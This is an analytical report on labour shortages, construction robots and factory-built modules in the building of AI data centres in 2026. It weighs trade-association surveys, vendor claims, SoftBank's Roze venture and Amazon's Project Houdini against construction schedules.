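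Labour shortages were the most common cause of project delays in the survey, cited by 42% of firms, compared with 29% for electrical equipment. These figures don't measure how long the delays lasted, and they cover all kinds of construction. Only 28% of respondents had worked on a data centre in the past year, and 58% of those who gave their size did $50 million of work or less a year. But the most common difficulty among firms that had done data-centre work was the availability of workers or subcontractors. Among firms that described the effects of data centres on the workforce, 58% said the projects had increased competition for skilled workers and 49% reported pressure on wages.

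The widely quoted claim that the industry needs 349,000 more workers in 2026 comes from a model rather than a survey, produced by Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), another trade association. According to ABC's note on its 2026 workforce shortage model, the association assumes about 3,450 new jobs for each extra $1 billion of forecast construction spending, then adds expected retirements. The result is the number of workers the whole industry needs to hire, which would be large even in a year when firms filled every post.

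The ratio also fits data centres badly, because so much of their cost is equipment. At the SemiAnalysis price of $14.6 million per MW, it would give about 50,000 jobs for a gigawatt built in one year, compared with 8,600 based on YazdanPanah's hours.

ABC's estimate of how many new workers construction needs fell from 546,000 in 2023 to 501,000, then 439,000, and then 349,000 in 2026, according to NCCER's *Construction Needs 349K New Workers in 2026* (2026). ENR's *Construction's Labor 'Relief' Masks Structural Risk as Demand Cools* attributes the latest fall to weaker demand for building, while data centres continue to take on electricians and mechanical tradespeople. ABC expects the figure to rise to 456,000 in 2027 because it forecasts that spending will grow again, according to Construction Executive's *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds*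 (2026).

Both associations have a stake in the subject. AGC uses its results to argue for public training money and a temporary visa for construction workers, and ABC runs a training programme with Meta. Their members may still have real difficulty hiring, but a firm that reports a shortage means that it cannot find enough qualified people at the pay it offers. A housebuilder that loses an electrician to a data centre, for example, reports a shortage that does not stop the data centre from being built.

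### Wages and workers who move

Pay is better evidence than opinion because it shows how much developers will spend to get workers. Crusoe raised wages by 30% to bring people to Abilene. Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* cites the hiring platform Skillit's finding that data-centre jobs pay about 32% more than other construction work. The job site Indeed found a 42% premium for hourly installation and maintenance jobs, according to PYMNTS's *Data Center Gold Rush Sparks Big Paydays for Electricians* (2026). None of the three figures appears to adjust for skill or experience, so some of the premium may reflect better-qualified workers.

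Local accounts from Abilene give larger pay gaps. Scotty Wristen, an electrical contractor, could pay about $20 an hour when data-centre jobs offered $35 plus overtime and living expenses, according to TechSpot's *AI data centers are delaying Texas housing projects by hiring away electricians*. By late November 2026, Wristen put the difference at three times or more and knew of a company that had lost 42 workers in one day, according to Townhall's *Critics Said AI Data Centers Don't Create Enough Jobs* (2026), which cites CNBC. Gene Lantrip, a builder who works with Wristen, told KSAT that houses were taking two months longer to finish. Much of the national coverage of Abilene's housebuilding relies on these two people, so the sample is small.

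Developers can afford to outbid housebuilders. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that a field electrician costs about $63 an hour with overtime and site premiums, which comes to roughly $230,000–300,000 per MW at the higher labour figures. A 30% rise in that hourly cost would add at most $90,000 per MW, about 0.6% of the cost of the building. The chips for one megawatt lose about $500,000 in value each month, so the rise pays for itself if it brings the opening forward by a week, provided that power and chips are ready.

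QTS estimates a much larger effect, with labour pressure having raised construction costs per MW by 20–30%. At the SemiAnalysis price, that would be about $3–4 million per MW, several times the entire wage bill for fit-out. QTS must be counting much more than wages, perhaps including contractors' margins and lost productivity.

High pay brought workers to Abilene quickly. Crusoe (2025) reported about 2,000 workers a day in March 2025 and expected nearly 5,000. W.Media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* put the number at 7,000 by November, and it later passed 9,000. Rosendin's crews in West Texas came from 37 states. Other developers will also have to attract workers from elsewhere, since 67% of planned data centres are in rural areas with few electricians, according to a Pew figure cited in EC&M's *The Rural Data Center Revolution*. The article describes contractors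 using overtime, incentives and worker camps to attract crews.

One site can grow this way without much affecting the national labour supply, but the whole industry cannot. The strain already shows in regional building costs, which rose more than 7% in a year in Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Dallas, compared with 3.9% nationally, according to Oxford Economics' *US data centre construction boom drives cost pressures*.

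### The case that something else binds first

Tom's Hardware's *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* ranks power as the main constraint and labour as a significant second. The sites in Epoch AI's records fit this ranking fairly well. Prometheus had finished tents without electricity, while Abilene went from cleared land to first operation in 16 months despite hiring problems. However, a labour shortage can also slow the construction of power plants and substations, so some of the delay attributed to power may come from a lack of workers.

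Others see equipment as a tighter limit than labour, citing the disputed claim that half of the American capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces the claim to a Bloomberg article about dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Even if the claim were right, it would be little evidence of whether electricians are in short supply.

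Weak demand elsewhere in construction could also free up workers. AGC and the software company Sage surveyed 951 firms in late 2025 (Global Construction Review, *Sinking expectations*). In that survey, 62% of firms named an economic slowdown as a major concern, more than the 57% that named finding workers (AGC, 2026). By the following summer, 37% of firms in the AGC and NCCER survey had cut their headcount by at least 5% over the year, slightly more than had increased it. An electrician from a cancelled office project can work on a data centre with some extra training. But 79% of the largest contractors were still adding staff, so the cuts are not happening where workers are needed most.

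An opinion piece in Townhall argues that higher pay and company-funded training will enlarge the workforce over time. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *美国 AI 巨头争抢熟练建筑工* that Meta and ABC are running a $115 million training academy, which has attracted thousands of applicants. Texas has made it easier for electricians licensed in Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to work there. That can help within months, but it moves electricians between states without adding to the national total.

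### How long it takes to train an electrician

An electrician's apprenticeship lasts four to five years, with about 2,000 hours of on-the-job training a year. Someone who starts in December 2026 will finish between late 2030 and late 2031. In that time, the power of the largest AI site would double five or six times if it kept growing at its recent rate. Higher wages can fill apprenticeships today but cannot produce many more qualified electricians before the end of the decade.

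Training programmes are also short of staff. CSIS reports that electricians with data-centre experience can earn $80,000–120,000 a year, while instructors' jobs often pay $50,000–70,000. Programmes therefore have to compete with developers for the people best able to teach. A training facility with high-voltage and liquid-cooling equipment often costs another $5–10 million. In the high case, CSIS thinks apprenticeship programmes would have to grow by at least half by 2030. Many apprentices also drop out before they qualify.

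About 20,000 electricians leave the trade each year and a third are between 50 and 70 years old, according to KSAT. Immigrant workers could fill gaps sooner, but Fortune (2026) reports that the Trump administration's immigration crackdown has largely cut off this traditional source of construction labour. In the short run, the remaining options are longer hours, workers from other industries, and methods that need fewer electricians on site, such as prefabrication or robots.

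Apprentices can pull cable and mount equipment under supervision long before they qualify, so the supply of labour can expand more easily than the supply of licensed electricians. But licensing rules reserve work on live circuits for fully trained electricians. They are therefore hardest to replace just before a hall opens, when crews energise and test the systems.

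## Robots on building sites: trials, deployments and their measured effect

In 2026, robots drill floors, drive piles and move earth on data-centre and power sites. Each machine does one repetitive task, mostly outdoors or on a bare concrete floor, and people still do nearly all of the electrical and mechanical work inside the building. Almost all the published results come from the manufacturers. Two machines, a floor-drilling robot and an automated pile driver, have enough published figures to check one claim against another.

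### Drilling floors

A data hall needs thousands of holes in its concrete floor for the stops that hold server racks in place and the legs that support overhead pipes and cables. Workers usually mark each position and drill it by hand. The tool brand DeWalt and August Robotics have developed a mobile robot that does both. The robot positions itself using the building's digital plans (Peterson, 2026, *All Auger-ee, DeWalt isn't Screwing Around with Concrete Working Robot*). It drills within about 3 mm of the planned spot and tries another angle if something is in the way, according to *9 weeks to 9 days* (Oitzman, 2026). It also extracts the dust. People still have to set up the robots, supervise them and fit the anchors into the holes.

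Twelve of the robots were in the field by late January 2026, and DeWalt began taking commercial orders in July. DeWalt's performance figures come from a pilot with one large technology company, which it does not name.

Fast Company gives the drilling time as 80 seconds for a hole 2 inches (5 cm) deep and 180 seconds for one 8 inches (20 cm) deep, including the time to find the position. The pilot averaged about 9,000 holes per construction phase. Drilling them at those speeds would take 200 to 450 robot-hours, or two to five days for four robots working around the clock. Oitzman reports that four robots take seven to nine days, compared with eight to nine weeks for manual layout and drilling. The figures are compatible if the robots run for one or two shifts a day, or spend some time setting up and moving between areas.

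DeWalt's claim that the robot is up to ten times faster than manual drilling is plausible for shallow holes. The companies say the robots freed 21,000 hours of labour in their first six months. If that figure covers the 90,000 to 108,000 holes drilled by January, each hole would have taken 12 to 14 minutes by hand. At that rate, a single robot would be about four times faster than manual drilling on deep holes and ten times faster on shallow ones.

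The cost figures are harder to reconcile. Building Design+Construction's *A new downward-drilling robot helps speed data center construction* reports that the robot cut the cost per hole from $65 to $20 in one project. In Fast Company Middle East, Bill Beck, who runs the tools business at DeWalt's parent company, Stanley Black & Decker, says only that manual drilling "could" cost about $65. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $63 an hour for a field electrician, 12 to 14 minutes of labour costs $12–15. That leaves about $50 for equipment, supervision and the contractor's margin, which seems like a lot. Either the $65 comes from an unusually expensive project or the 21,000 hours understate the manual work.

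Saving $45 on each of 9,000 holes comes to about $400,000, less than 0.1% of the $730 million cost of a conventional 50 MW building.

The companies have published two totals for the time saved. August Robotics' *DEWALT Unveils the World's First Downward Drilling, Fleet-Capable Robot* (2026) covers the first ten phases of the pilot, and Stanley Black & Decker's *Revolutionizing Construction* (2026) covers 26. The middle row below shows the difference between the two totals.

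| Period | Phases | Holes | Weeks saved | Weeks saved per phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to January 2026 | 10 | 90,000 | 80 | 8.0 |
| January to July 2026 | 16 | 140,000 | 110 | 6.9 |
| Total | 26 | 230,000 | 190 | 7.3 |

Cutting the drilling from eight or nine weeks to seven to nine days saves 6.7 to 8 weeks, about the same as the average saving per phase in the table. The companies therefore probably added up the weeks saved on drilling alone, which does not show that the halls opened seven weeks sooner. The 190 weeks are also a total for 26 phases, and one building can have several phases.

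### How much sooner a hall could open

A conventional build takes 18 to 24 months, or about 90 weeks at the midpoint. If drilling lies entirely on the critical path, the share of the build time that a robot saves is

saving = (t / T) × (1 − 1/s),

where t is the time that manual drilling takes, T is the whole build time and s is how many times faster the robots finish the job. With t = 8.5 weeks, T = 90 weeks and s = 7.4, the saving is about 8%. A robot that drilled every hole instantly would raise this only to 9%, because the other 81.5 weeks would stay the same.

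A typical project could gain at most eight percent. Beck told Fast Company that builders cannot start the next stage until the drilling is done, and Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) also puts drilling on the critical path. But that article relies on DeWalt's announcement and was written with help from an OpenAI model, so it is not really independent evidence.

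Builders can often avoid most of the wait by drilling the floor in sections. If pipe and cable crews can start once a quarter of the floor is ready, and work no faster than the drillers ahead of them, manual drilling delays them by about two weeks instead of eight and a half. Drilling robots would then bring the finish forward by less than two weeks, or about 2% of the build time.

A contractor could also hire more people to drill. The 21,000 hours come to about 2,100 per phase, or six people working full-time for eight or nine weeks. Twelve people could finish in a little over four weeks. If drilling were delaying a hall full of chips that lose $25 million in value a month, the extra wages would be trivial. Contractors have let the job run for two months, which suggests that drilling often isn't what delays the opening, although it could also mean that they cannot find six more workers.

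The effect on the build rate is smaller still. Fitting out a 50 MW hall takes about 600,000 field hours, so saving 2,100 of them would reduce the labour by 0.35%. The companies do not give the size of a phase, but even if it were only 10 MW, the reduction would be less than 2%.

DPR Construction, the largest data-centre contractor in the United States, planned to test the robot in 2026, according to Fast Company Middle East. That test could provide better evidence, because DPR knows when its other crews start work on each floor and could measure whether faster drilling lets them start sooner.

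### Driving piles for Hyperion

Robots are driving piles for a solar project in Louisiana that will help to power Meta's Hyperion campus, also in the state, which will have more than 2 GW of computing capacity. The steel piles that support the panels are about 14 feet (4.3 metres) long and weigh around 200 pounds (90 kg) each. Ticong (2026), in *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*, reports that ten machines from Built Robotics are driving nearly 1,000 piles a day and doing more than half of the piling. The figures come from an interview that Built's chief executive, Noah Ready-Campbell, gave to Business Insider.

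Built fits large construction machines with cameras, satellite positioning and software so they can work inside a marked-off area without a driver. ENR's *Blattner Picks Autonomous Pile Drivers From Built Robotics for Solar Projects* describes two excavators working together, one holding the pile in position while the other drives it. The machines carry their own piles and stop if they detect someone nearby. Workers refuel and restock them and supervise the job, a role Ready-Campbell compares to a foreman's.

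The rate at Hyperion is well below what Built advertised earlier. In 2023 the company estimated that its RPD 35 machine could install 300 piles a day with a crew of two, compared with about 100 for a conventional crew (pv magazine, 2023). Ten machines driving 1,000 piles a day average 100 each. If they work in pairs, each pair drives 200, two thirds of the advertised rate. Ground conditions may explain some of the gap, because crews sent the robots into the swampiest parts of the site, where a conventional crew would probably also drive fewer than 100 piles a day.

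Built's claims about labour vary too. Ready-Campbell estimates that a conventional crew would need three to four times as many workers to match the ten robots. In an interview with theCUBE, he cited a customer's time study that found twice as many piles per hour of labour. The time study is better evidence because a customer measured it, although Built reported the result.

According to the ENR article, robots running 24 hours a day installed 2.5 times as many piles per week on some projects. If the robots ran all 168 hours of the week and a conventional crew worked 50, the robots worked 3.4 times as long for 2.5 times the output, which would make them about a quarter slower per hour. Robots can still shorten the schedule by working at night, but a contractor could get part of that gain by adding a second shift, if it could find the workers.

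By September 2025 Built's robots had worked on five solar projects for Blattner, a large renewable-energy contractor, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Blattner and Built Robotics Announce Contract to Improve Safety in Solar Construction* (2025). The first reason Blattner gives for using them is safety, since piling involves heavy steel and large hammers. Blattner has since signed a further contract, which is a good sign that the machines work, whatever their exact rate.

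The robots have little effect on Hyperion's total labour. If two people attend each machine, as in the 2023 claim, ten machines need 20 people. Ready-Campbell estimates that a conventional crew would need 60 to 80, so the robots would free 40 to 60 workers. Meta expects more than 5,000 skilled workers at the campus itself at the peak of construction.

Piling can easily be on the critical path of a solar farm, since the panels can't be mounted until the piles are in. But faster piling would bring forward Hyperion's opening only if the campus had to wait for that farm. Meta plans to have the utility Entergy add clean energy to the grid to match what the campus uses, and the grid can also supply the campus from other plants.

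### Solar panels and earthmoving

After the piles are in, crews have to mount the panels. Charge Robotics, a company profiled by MIT News, brings a portable factory to the solar farm. Its assembly line joins panels, brackets and fasteners into 40-foot sections weighing about 800 pounds, and a robotic vehicle carries each section to its place. The company says the system automates all mechanical installation except piling. Terabase, a competitor, has a similar assembly line called Terafab and has raised $200 million, according to PV Tech's *Terabase raises US$130 million to scale up automated project construction work*.

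Built's machines also dig cable trenches for solar farms. Together, these systems could do most of the heavy work, leaving people to connect the wiring and test it. Ready-Campbell says solar and batteries account for over 80% of new American energy infrastructure. CSIS estimates that building power plants takes more labour per megawatt than building data centres, so robots could relieve the labour shortage more on solar farms than in data halls. That depends on new data centres using solar power, and the developers of several of the largest have built gas plants instead.

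Autonomous earthmoving could save more time than floor drilling, because groundworks take four to six months of a conventional build. If machines working through the night cut this by a third, they would save six to nine weeks. The full saving isn't achievable, because groundworks include concrete foundations, and faster digging doesn't shorten the time they need to harden.

Gravis Robotics, a Swiss company, fits excavators with self-driving software. Autonomous Solutions, Inc. (ASI), of Utah, sells software called Mobius that runs mixed fleets of trucks, bulldozers and loaders from different makers. People still have to plan the work, mark out the area and keep the machines running. Public reports on both companies give much more detail about their funding than about how much earth they have moved on data-centre sites, so it is too early to estimate the time saved.

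### Layout marking, drywall and progress scanning

Before crews can install walls or equipment, someone has to mark the positions on the floor. In 2019, August Robotics launched Lionel, a robot that prints these marks from a digital plan. It measures each mark separately, so a small error in one does not carry over to the next. According to Oitzman, Lionel robots have printed marks on more than 300 million square feet of floor (about 28 million square metres). That total includes exhibition halls, for which the company designed the robot, so it doesn't show how widely builders use it. People still have to build to the marks and catch any errors in the plan.

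After workers hang the wall boards, drywall robots such as the one developed by the San Francisco company Canvas spray and sand the compound that covers the joints. These robots are useful in offices and hospitals, but fitting out a data centre is mainly electrical and mechanical work, so finishing drywall faster would have little effect on the schedule.

In progress scanning, a robot, drone or person carries cameras through the site, and software compares the images with the digital model of the building. The software can flag a missing pipe support before another crew covers the gap, but someone still has to fix the problem. Data Center Frontier predicts that avoiding rework this way would be worth more than faster drilling, but gives no measurements of how much rework scanning prevents. The prediction may well be right, because an error that technicians find during commissioning can directly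 delay the opening.

### Work that still has no proven robot

Pulling and terminating cable is the most important example. Terminating a power cable means cutting it to length, stripping the insulation, fitting a metal lug and bolting the lug to the right terminal at the right tightness. A worker must then label and test the connection. The cable is heavy and bends differently each time, and the worker often has to reach into a cramped cabinet. Powered winches already help pull cable, but people guide it around corners and make the connections.

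Pipefitting is difficult for similar reasons. Liquid cooling has added a lot of pipework to AI data centres, and every joint has to be clean and watertight. Automatic welding heads can make a consistent weld once the pipe ends are clamped together, but a pipefitter still has to line up two long pipes in a space that may not quite match the drawing.

Fault-finding combines reasoning with manual work. If a sensor sends no data during commissioning, the cause could be a loose wire, a wrong address or a broken sensor. Software can narrow down the cause, and AI models are probably already good enough to do much of the reasoning. But someone still has to open the panel, move a wire and test again, sometimes close to live equipment.

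Data Center Frontier lists cabling among the tasks that remain difficult for robots in operating data centres, where a mistake can cause an outage. A hall under construction has no running computers to disrupt, so mistakes are less serious, but its cables are often heavier and the surroundings change every day. According to the article, basic manual tasks in operating halls should move from remote control towards partial autonomy within two to four years, or between early 2028 and early 2030. Full cabling would presumably take longer.

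These tasks matter more than drilling because they require so much skilled labour. SemiAnalysis estimates that electricians alone work 30–40% of all construction hours. The drilling robot saves only a few thousand hours of simpler work per phase.

### Outside measurements and the productivity record

Academic comparisons of robots with manual work are rare. *Safety, quality, schedule, and cost impacts of ten construction robots* (Brosque and Fischer, 2022), a study conducted with contractors, compares ten robots with the usual methods and generally finds larger savings in time than in cost. The results support the manufacturers' basic claim that robots can speed up individual tasks, but this does not always shorten the whole project.

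Goolsbee and Syverson (2023), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, found that value added per US construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Output per worker in the American economy as a whole roughly doubled over the same period. Builders adopted better power tools, laser levels and computer-aided design in those decades, so labour-saving inventions are not enough to make the whole industry more productive.

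One possible explanation is that the statistics are wrong, because it is hard to separate rising prices from better buildings. Goolsbee and Syverson tested this by measuring the homes and floor area built per worker in housebuilding. Both had also stagnated or fallen, so measurement error cannot explain the whole problem. They also found that the industry had become worse at turning materials into finished buildings, and that work had not shifted towards the states with the most productive builders, whereas in most industries more efficient producers take business from the rest.

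D'Amico, Glaeser, Gyourko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, blame land-use rules for the stagnation. They argue that these rules keep housing projects small, which keeps firms small and gives them little reason to invest in new methods. They point out that the number of homes built per worker rose rapidly between 1940 and 1970, before the rules tightened. Construction can therefore become more productive when builders can work at scale.

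If this explanation is right, robots should do better on large data centres than in housing. A few wealthy customers order many similar halls from big contractors, who can spread the cost of a robot over several projects. In DeWalt's pilot, for example, one customer used the same machines on 26 phases. The time a robot saves is also worth more because an idle hall costs so much.

Data halls are less repetitive than they look, however, because their designs change. As racks came to draw far more power, designers had to change the electrical supply and add liquid cooling. A robot built for one design may not suit the next, and liquid cooling added pipework, which robots are bad at installing.

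Learned control is the other reason to expect a break with the past. Engineers have traditionally programmed each of a robot's movements, which works as long as the surroundings match the plan. With learned control, they train a model on simulations, recordings of people doing the work, or data from earlier jobs, so that the robot can adjust to what it finds. Multiply Labs is doing this with Nvidia's software to automate laboratory work in drug manufacturing, according to Data Center Frontier. On building sites, Built is using survey robots to collect data from active solar projects. It plans to improve its models with this data and extend them to other machines and tasks, according to GRASP Lab's *Built Robotics and Penn Engineering's xLAB Partner to Advance Physical AI*.

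The results from 2026 are only weak evidence for this argument. The drilling robot follows coordinates on a flat floor, and the pile drivers repeat one operation in an area closed to other workers. Neither has to handle a flexible cable or share a crowded room with other trades. Thibault (2026) notes in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* that small machines for repetitive tasks have been the most successful for years, but thinks this is beginning to change.

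The long stagnation is not strong evidence against learned control either, because for almost all of those 50 years no robot could adapt to a new site. It gives more reason to doubt that cheap single-task robots will spread quickly through the industry. If a robot could reliably terminate cable in several data halls, and a contractor published the hours saved, that would be much stronger evidence of a change than more records in drilling.

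### SoftBank's plans for Roze

The largest bet on robots for data-centre construction comes from SoftBank, the Japanese investment group. In April 2026, the Financial Times reported that SoftBank was creating a company, Roze, to build AI data centres and use robots to make the work more efficient. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Roze might absorb SB Energy, a SoftBank company that was already building a 1.2 GW campus for OpenAI. SoftBank wanted to list Roze in the United States at a valuation of $100 billion, although Roze had no product and had published no revenue, according to Capacity's *SoftBank plans $100bn US IPO for AI and robotics firm Roze* (2026).

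SoftBank has since invested in several companies that could supply the technology. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Weighs Deal for Robotics Startup Gravis* (2026) reported that SoftBank was considering taking over Gravis in stages and would hold the company inside Roze. In August SoftBank led a $200 million funding round for Gravis. *SoftBank invests $225M in ASI and forms autonomous construction venture* (Dina, 2026) reports that SoftBank invested $225 million in ASI in September and formed a joint venture with it. The venture is aimed at roads, airports and railways, and the partners did not disclose their stakes. SoftBank's Vision Fund had also financed Terabase's solar assembly line.

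These investments are in earthmoving and solar assembly, where the machines are closest to practical use, and do little for wiring and pipework. SoftBank's largest robotics purchase, a $5.4 billion deal for the robotics division of the Swiss company ABB, would give it an established maker of industrial robots. But on 5 November 2026, ABB announced that Chinese authorities had barred SoftBank from taking over the division's business in China, its largest market, according to dpa-AFX's *ABB-Verkauf der Robotiksparte an Softbank durch China blockiert*. The two companies are still working on the deal and considering whether to separate the Chinese business, according to The Business Times' *SoftBank to face scrutiny of AI strategy at Q2 earnings after sell-off*.

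SoftBank also has less money to spend than it did in the spring. On 10 November it reported a quarterly loss of $7.1 billion, which included a $3.7 billion writedown on American data-centre projects. Lee's *SoftBank posts $7 bn loss as US data centre costs mount* reports that the writedown covered non-refundable payments to reserve power equipment. SoftBank is now reviewing how it buys such equipment. One analyst quoted by The Business Times thought the company might have to stop investing and sell some of its holdings.

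SoftBank has also sought $100 billion from investors in the Middle East for a fund that would buy companies and use AI and robotics to improve how they operate, according to Tom's Hardware's *SoftBank seeks $100 billion for AI-refined projects from Middle Eastern investors*. Roze's status is unclear, since neither Lee nor The Business Times mentions it in reporting on SoftBank's finances in November.

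## Factory-built modules and automated design: estimates from construction schedules

Prefabrication has changed data-centre construction much more than robots have, because much of the wiring and pipework that robots cannot yet do on site can be done in factories. Bontigui and colleagues track over 1,000 sites that use some form of prefabrication, totalling more than 61 GW of capacity. They estimate that a fully modular 50 MW hall takes 12 to 18 months to build, about 36% less time than a conventional one.

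Their estimate isn't fully independent, since the analysts had help from Schneider Electric, QTS and several other companies that make or use modules.

### What the factories make

Concrete panels cast in a factory save builders from waiting for each pour to harden on site, but the gain is limited if the building stays complicated. A two-storey precast building in Ashburn, Virginia, still took the operator CloudHQ 18 to 20 months. Simpler steel buildings save more. At Cedar Rapids, Iowa, QTS completed the steel frame for a 420 MW phase about five months after groundbreaking and delivered the building after about 11. At Abilene, each building used roughly 672 factory-made wall panels. Crews put up 15 to 20 a day and had each building weatherproof in under eight weeks.

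The simplest factory product inside the shell is a skid, a group of components on an open frame. A skid with walls and a roof is called a module. A power module contains the switchgear, batteries and other equipment for one section of the hall. A cooling skid holds the pumps and heat exchangers that send liquid to the racks, so the crew on site only has to connect two pipe loops and a power feed. Factories also make sections of the computer hall. Schneider's version has overhead power rails, pipes and cables for up to 40 racks.

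The largest products are whole data-centre blocks. The equipment maker Vertiv sells one called MegaMod, whose 1 MW version measures about 26.5 by 24 metres and ships in pieces. For bigger sites, Vertiv offers standard 12.5 MW blocks called OneCore. Modular data centres have mostly served small projects so far, according to ServerNews' *Как по волшебству*. But the former bitcoin miner Hut 8 is using OneCore for a much larger campus in Corpus Christi, Texas, with a 704 MW lease, which would need more than 50 blocks.

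### The schedule, phase by phase

The conventional column below uses the midpoints of the SemiAnalysis schedule. The modular column is a reconstruction that fits the analysts' total, using the shell time from Abilene and assuming that groundworks and commissioning take as long as in a conventional build. The lower fit-out figure is the SemiAnalysis estimate for a hall with factory-built power equipment, and the higher one assumes fit-out time falls in proportion to field hours.

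| Phase | Conventional (months) | Fully modular (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Groundworks | 5 | 5 |
| Shell | 3.5 | 2 |
| Fit-out | 9 | 2.5–3.5 |
| Commissioning | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Whole build | 22 | 14–15 |

Most of the saving comes from fit-out. Groundworks and commissioning take 9.5 months in both columns, so even if the shell and fit-out took no time, the build would be only 57% shorter.

Builders save less time when they prefabricate less of the data centre. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that a hall with factory-built electrical and mechanical skids takes around 17 months to build. In a narrower comparison that covers only the power equipment, build time falls from 16.7 months to 13. Whole prefabricated blocks could cut build time to about 12 months.

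The industry has already made some of these gains, because most builders now buy part of their electrical equipment preassembled. A fully modular hall takes only about 30% less time to build than this current practice, which implies that the usual build today takes about 20 months. Current schedules therefore already include roughly two of the eight months that prefabrication can save.

### Why hours fall more than months

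With factory-built systems, fit-out takes 4,500 field hours per MW instead of 12,000, a reduction of 63%. Licensed electricians' on-site hours fall by about 85%.

Build time falls by much less because fit-out accounts for only 9 of the 22 months. Cutting fit-out time by 63% would shorten the whole build by 26%, and building the shell faster as well would raise that to about 33%. The rest of the schedule depends on digging, waiting for concrete to harden, and testing, which take nearly as long even with fewer electricians on site.

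The time saved also depends on the size of the crew. At 4,500 hours per MW, a 50 MW hall needs 225,000 field hours. Three hundred full-time workers, the peak crew on a conventional build, would take four and a half months. Finishing in 3.5 months would take about 390 workers, and finishing in 2.5 months would take about 540. A builder who uses prefabrication to shrink the crew gives up some of the speed.

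Prefabrication could do more for the build rate. Chmura estimated that a whole conventional build takes about 17,200 hours of work per MW. Moving 7,500 of those hours off site would leave 9,700, so the same number of site workers could complete nearly 1.8 times as many megawatts a year. The number of electricians needed on site would fall proportionally further. Fitting out 10 GW a year would take about 2,700 to 3,600 of them instead of 18,000 to 24,000. The factories would need workers too, but they can hire where electricians are easier to find.

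By SemiAnalysis's figures, a fully modular hall costs about $13.5 million per MW instead of $14.6 million, just under 8% less. The saving is small because switchgear and transformers cost the same wherever workers install them, and the module maker adds its own profit margin to the site contractor's. In Schneider's own comparison, module hardware costs about 40% more than traditional hardware, but the total cost is 13% lower once savings in design and installation labour are included. On a 50 MW hall, the SemiAnalysis saving is $55 million, about as much as the chips inside lose in value in two months.

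### What the vendors' percentages measure

Vendors advertise savings of 50 to 85%, but most of these figures cover only part of the work.

| Claim | Time saved | Work covered |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv SmartRun | Up to 85% | Overhead power rails and the panels that contain hot air |
| Schneider modules | 60% | Power and cooling equipment |
| Vertiv MegaMod | Up to 50% | Deploying the module, compared with building it on site |
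| Flex modules | At least 30% | Whole projects |
| SemiAnalysis model | About 36% | Groundbreaking to ready for computers |

Of these vendors, only Flex, a contract manufacturer, makes a claim about a whole project, and its figure is close to SemiAnalysis's. The other vendors' claims cover only parts of a project, so they could all be true without contradicting Flex's. For example, a product that cuts 85% from a two-month task on the critical path saves about seven weeks, or 8% of a conventional build.

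DQ Channels' *Vertiv and NVIDIA target faster AI factory deployment with integrated design* reports claims the two companies made at a conference in Berlin. In their model, configuring and checking a design takes 3 days instead of 30, and deployment takes 45 days instead of 90. Computers would start about 10 weeks sooner and produce up to 30% more output in the first 12 months.

The 30% appears to depend on when those 12 months start. If they start with the design work, the computers run for 317 days instead of 245, which is 29% more. Over five years from the same date, the gain would be about 4%. The model also leaves out groundworks and most of the other construction. Polar Data Centres is using Vertiv's modules for a 41 MW first phase at Herøya in Norway. This phase is close enough in size to the SemiAnalysis hall to be a useful test if the company publishes its dates.

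### Amazon's Project Houdini

Amazon is a better source on the savings than the vendors because it buys this equipment rather than selling it. In April 2026, Business Insider reported on internal AWS documents about a plan called Project Houdini. Preparing a conventional data hall for servers takes 60,000 to 80,000 labour hours over about 15 weeks, according to the documents as described in Mint's *What is Project Houdini?* Crews install the racks, power wiring and cables in sequence. Under Houdini, factories would build the hall in sections about 45 feet (14 metres) long, with the racks, wiring and cables already in place. Servers could go in after two or three weeks, and the project would save up to 50,000 electrician hours on site.

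Those hours are 63 to 83% of the total, which is consistent with the 63% reduction in the SemiAnalysis model. The agreement is encouraging, but the AWS figure was a forecast, and Bontigui and colleagues had already seen the Houdini numbers. They give the 50,000 hours as a saving per module, which cannot be right if a hall made of several modules takes at most 80,000 hours. They also give the weight of each section as 2,000 pounds, which looks like a misprint for the 20,000 pounds (9 tonnes) reported by Mint.

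Cutting 15 weeks to two or three saves at least 80% of the time spent on that step. It would shorten a 90-week conventional build by 13 or 14% if no other work could proceed during that step.

AWS also has targets for longer parts of the schedule. Bontigui and colleagues report a target of about 25 weeks from construction start to the first server room. Conventional groundworks alone take 17 to 26 weeks, so the 25 weeks probably begin after most of that work. A repost of another Business Insider report, *Amazon's race to 'future-proof' AI data centers for power-hungry new tech* (2026), gives a target of under 35 weeks from the start of the shell for a related project called Titus. The two targets must use different definitions or apply to different buildings, since the Titus target is longer even though it apparently starts later.

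Shih (2026) noted in *Amazon's Project Houdini reported to be underway* that Amazon had not officially confirmed the project. Houdini was due to be ready by August, according to El HuffPost's *El plan de Amazon para fabricar centros de datos para la IA*. In December, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, Matt Wood, gave some results for the company's building programme as a whole. He said that factories now do about half of its electrical and mechanical work, and that the time from signing a lease to having a site ready had fallen from roughly 30 months to 12, according to MarketBeat's machine-written report *Amazon.com Speeds Data Center Builds, Boosts Trainium4 AI Chip Target*.

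A 60% fall, from 30 months to 12, is much larger than the SemiAnalysis model implies. In that model, a conventional project takes 30 months including permits, and a modular one takes 24 to 30. Permitting takes a year, which would leave almost no time for construction in a 12-month schedule, so AWS may now be leasing sites that already have permits or even buildings.

The projects are probably smaller too. EconoTimes' *AWS Reworks Expansion to Add Data Center Capacity in About One Year* (2026) reports that AWS counts capacity releases by individual room and expects more than 20 rooms to enter service each week, which is over 1,000 a year. Even if AWS added 10 GW annually, the average room would have less than 10 MW, a fifth of the size of the SemiAnalysis hall.

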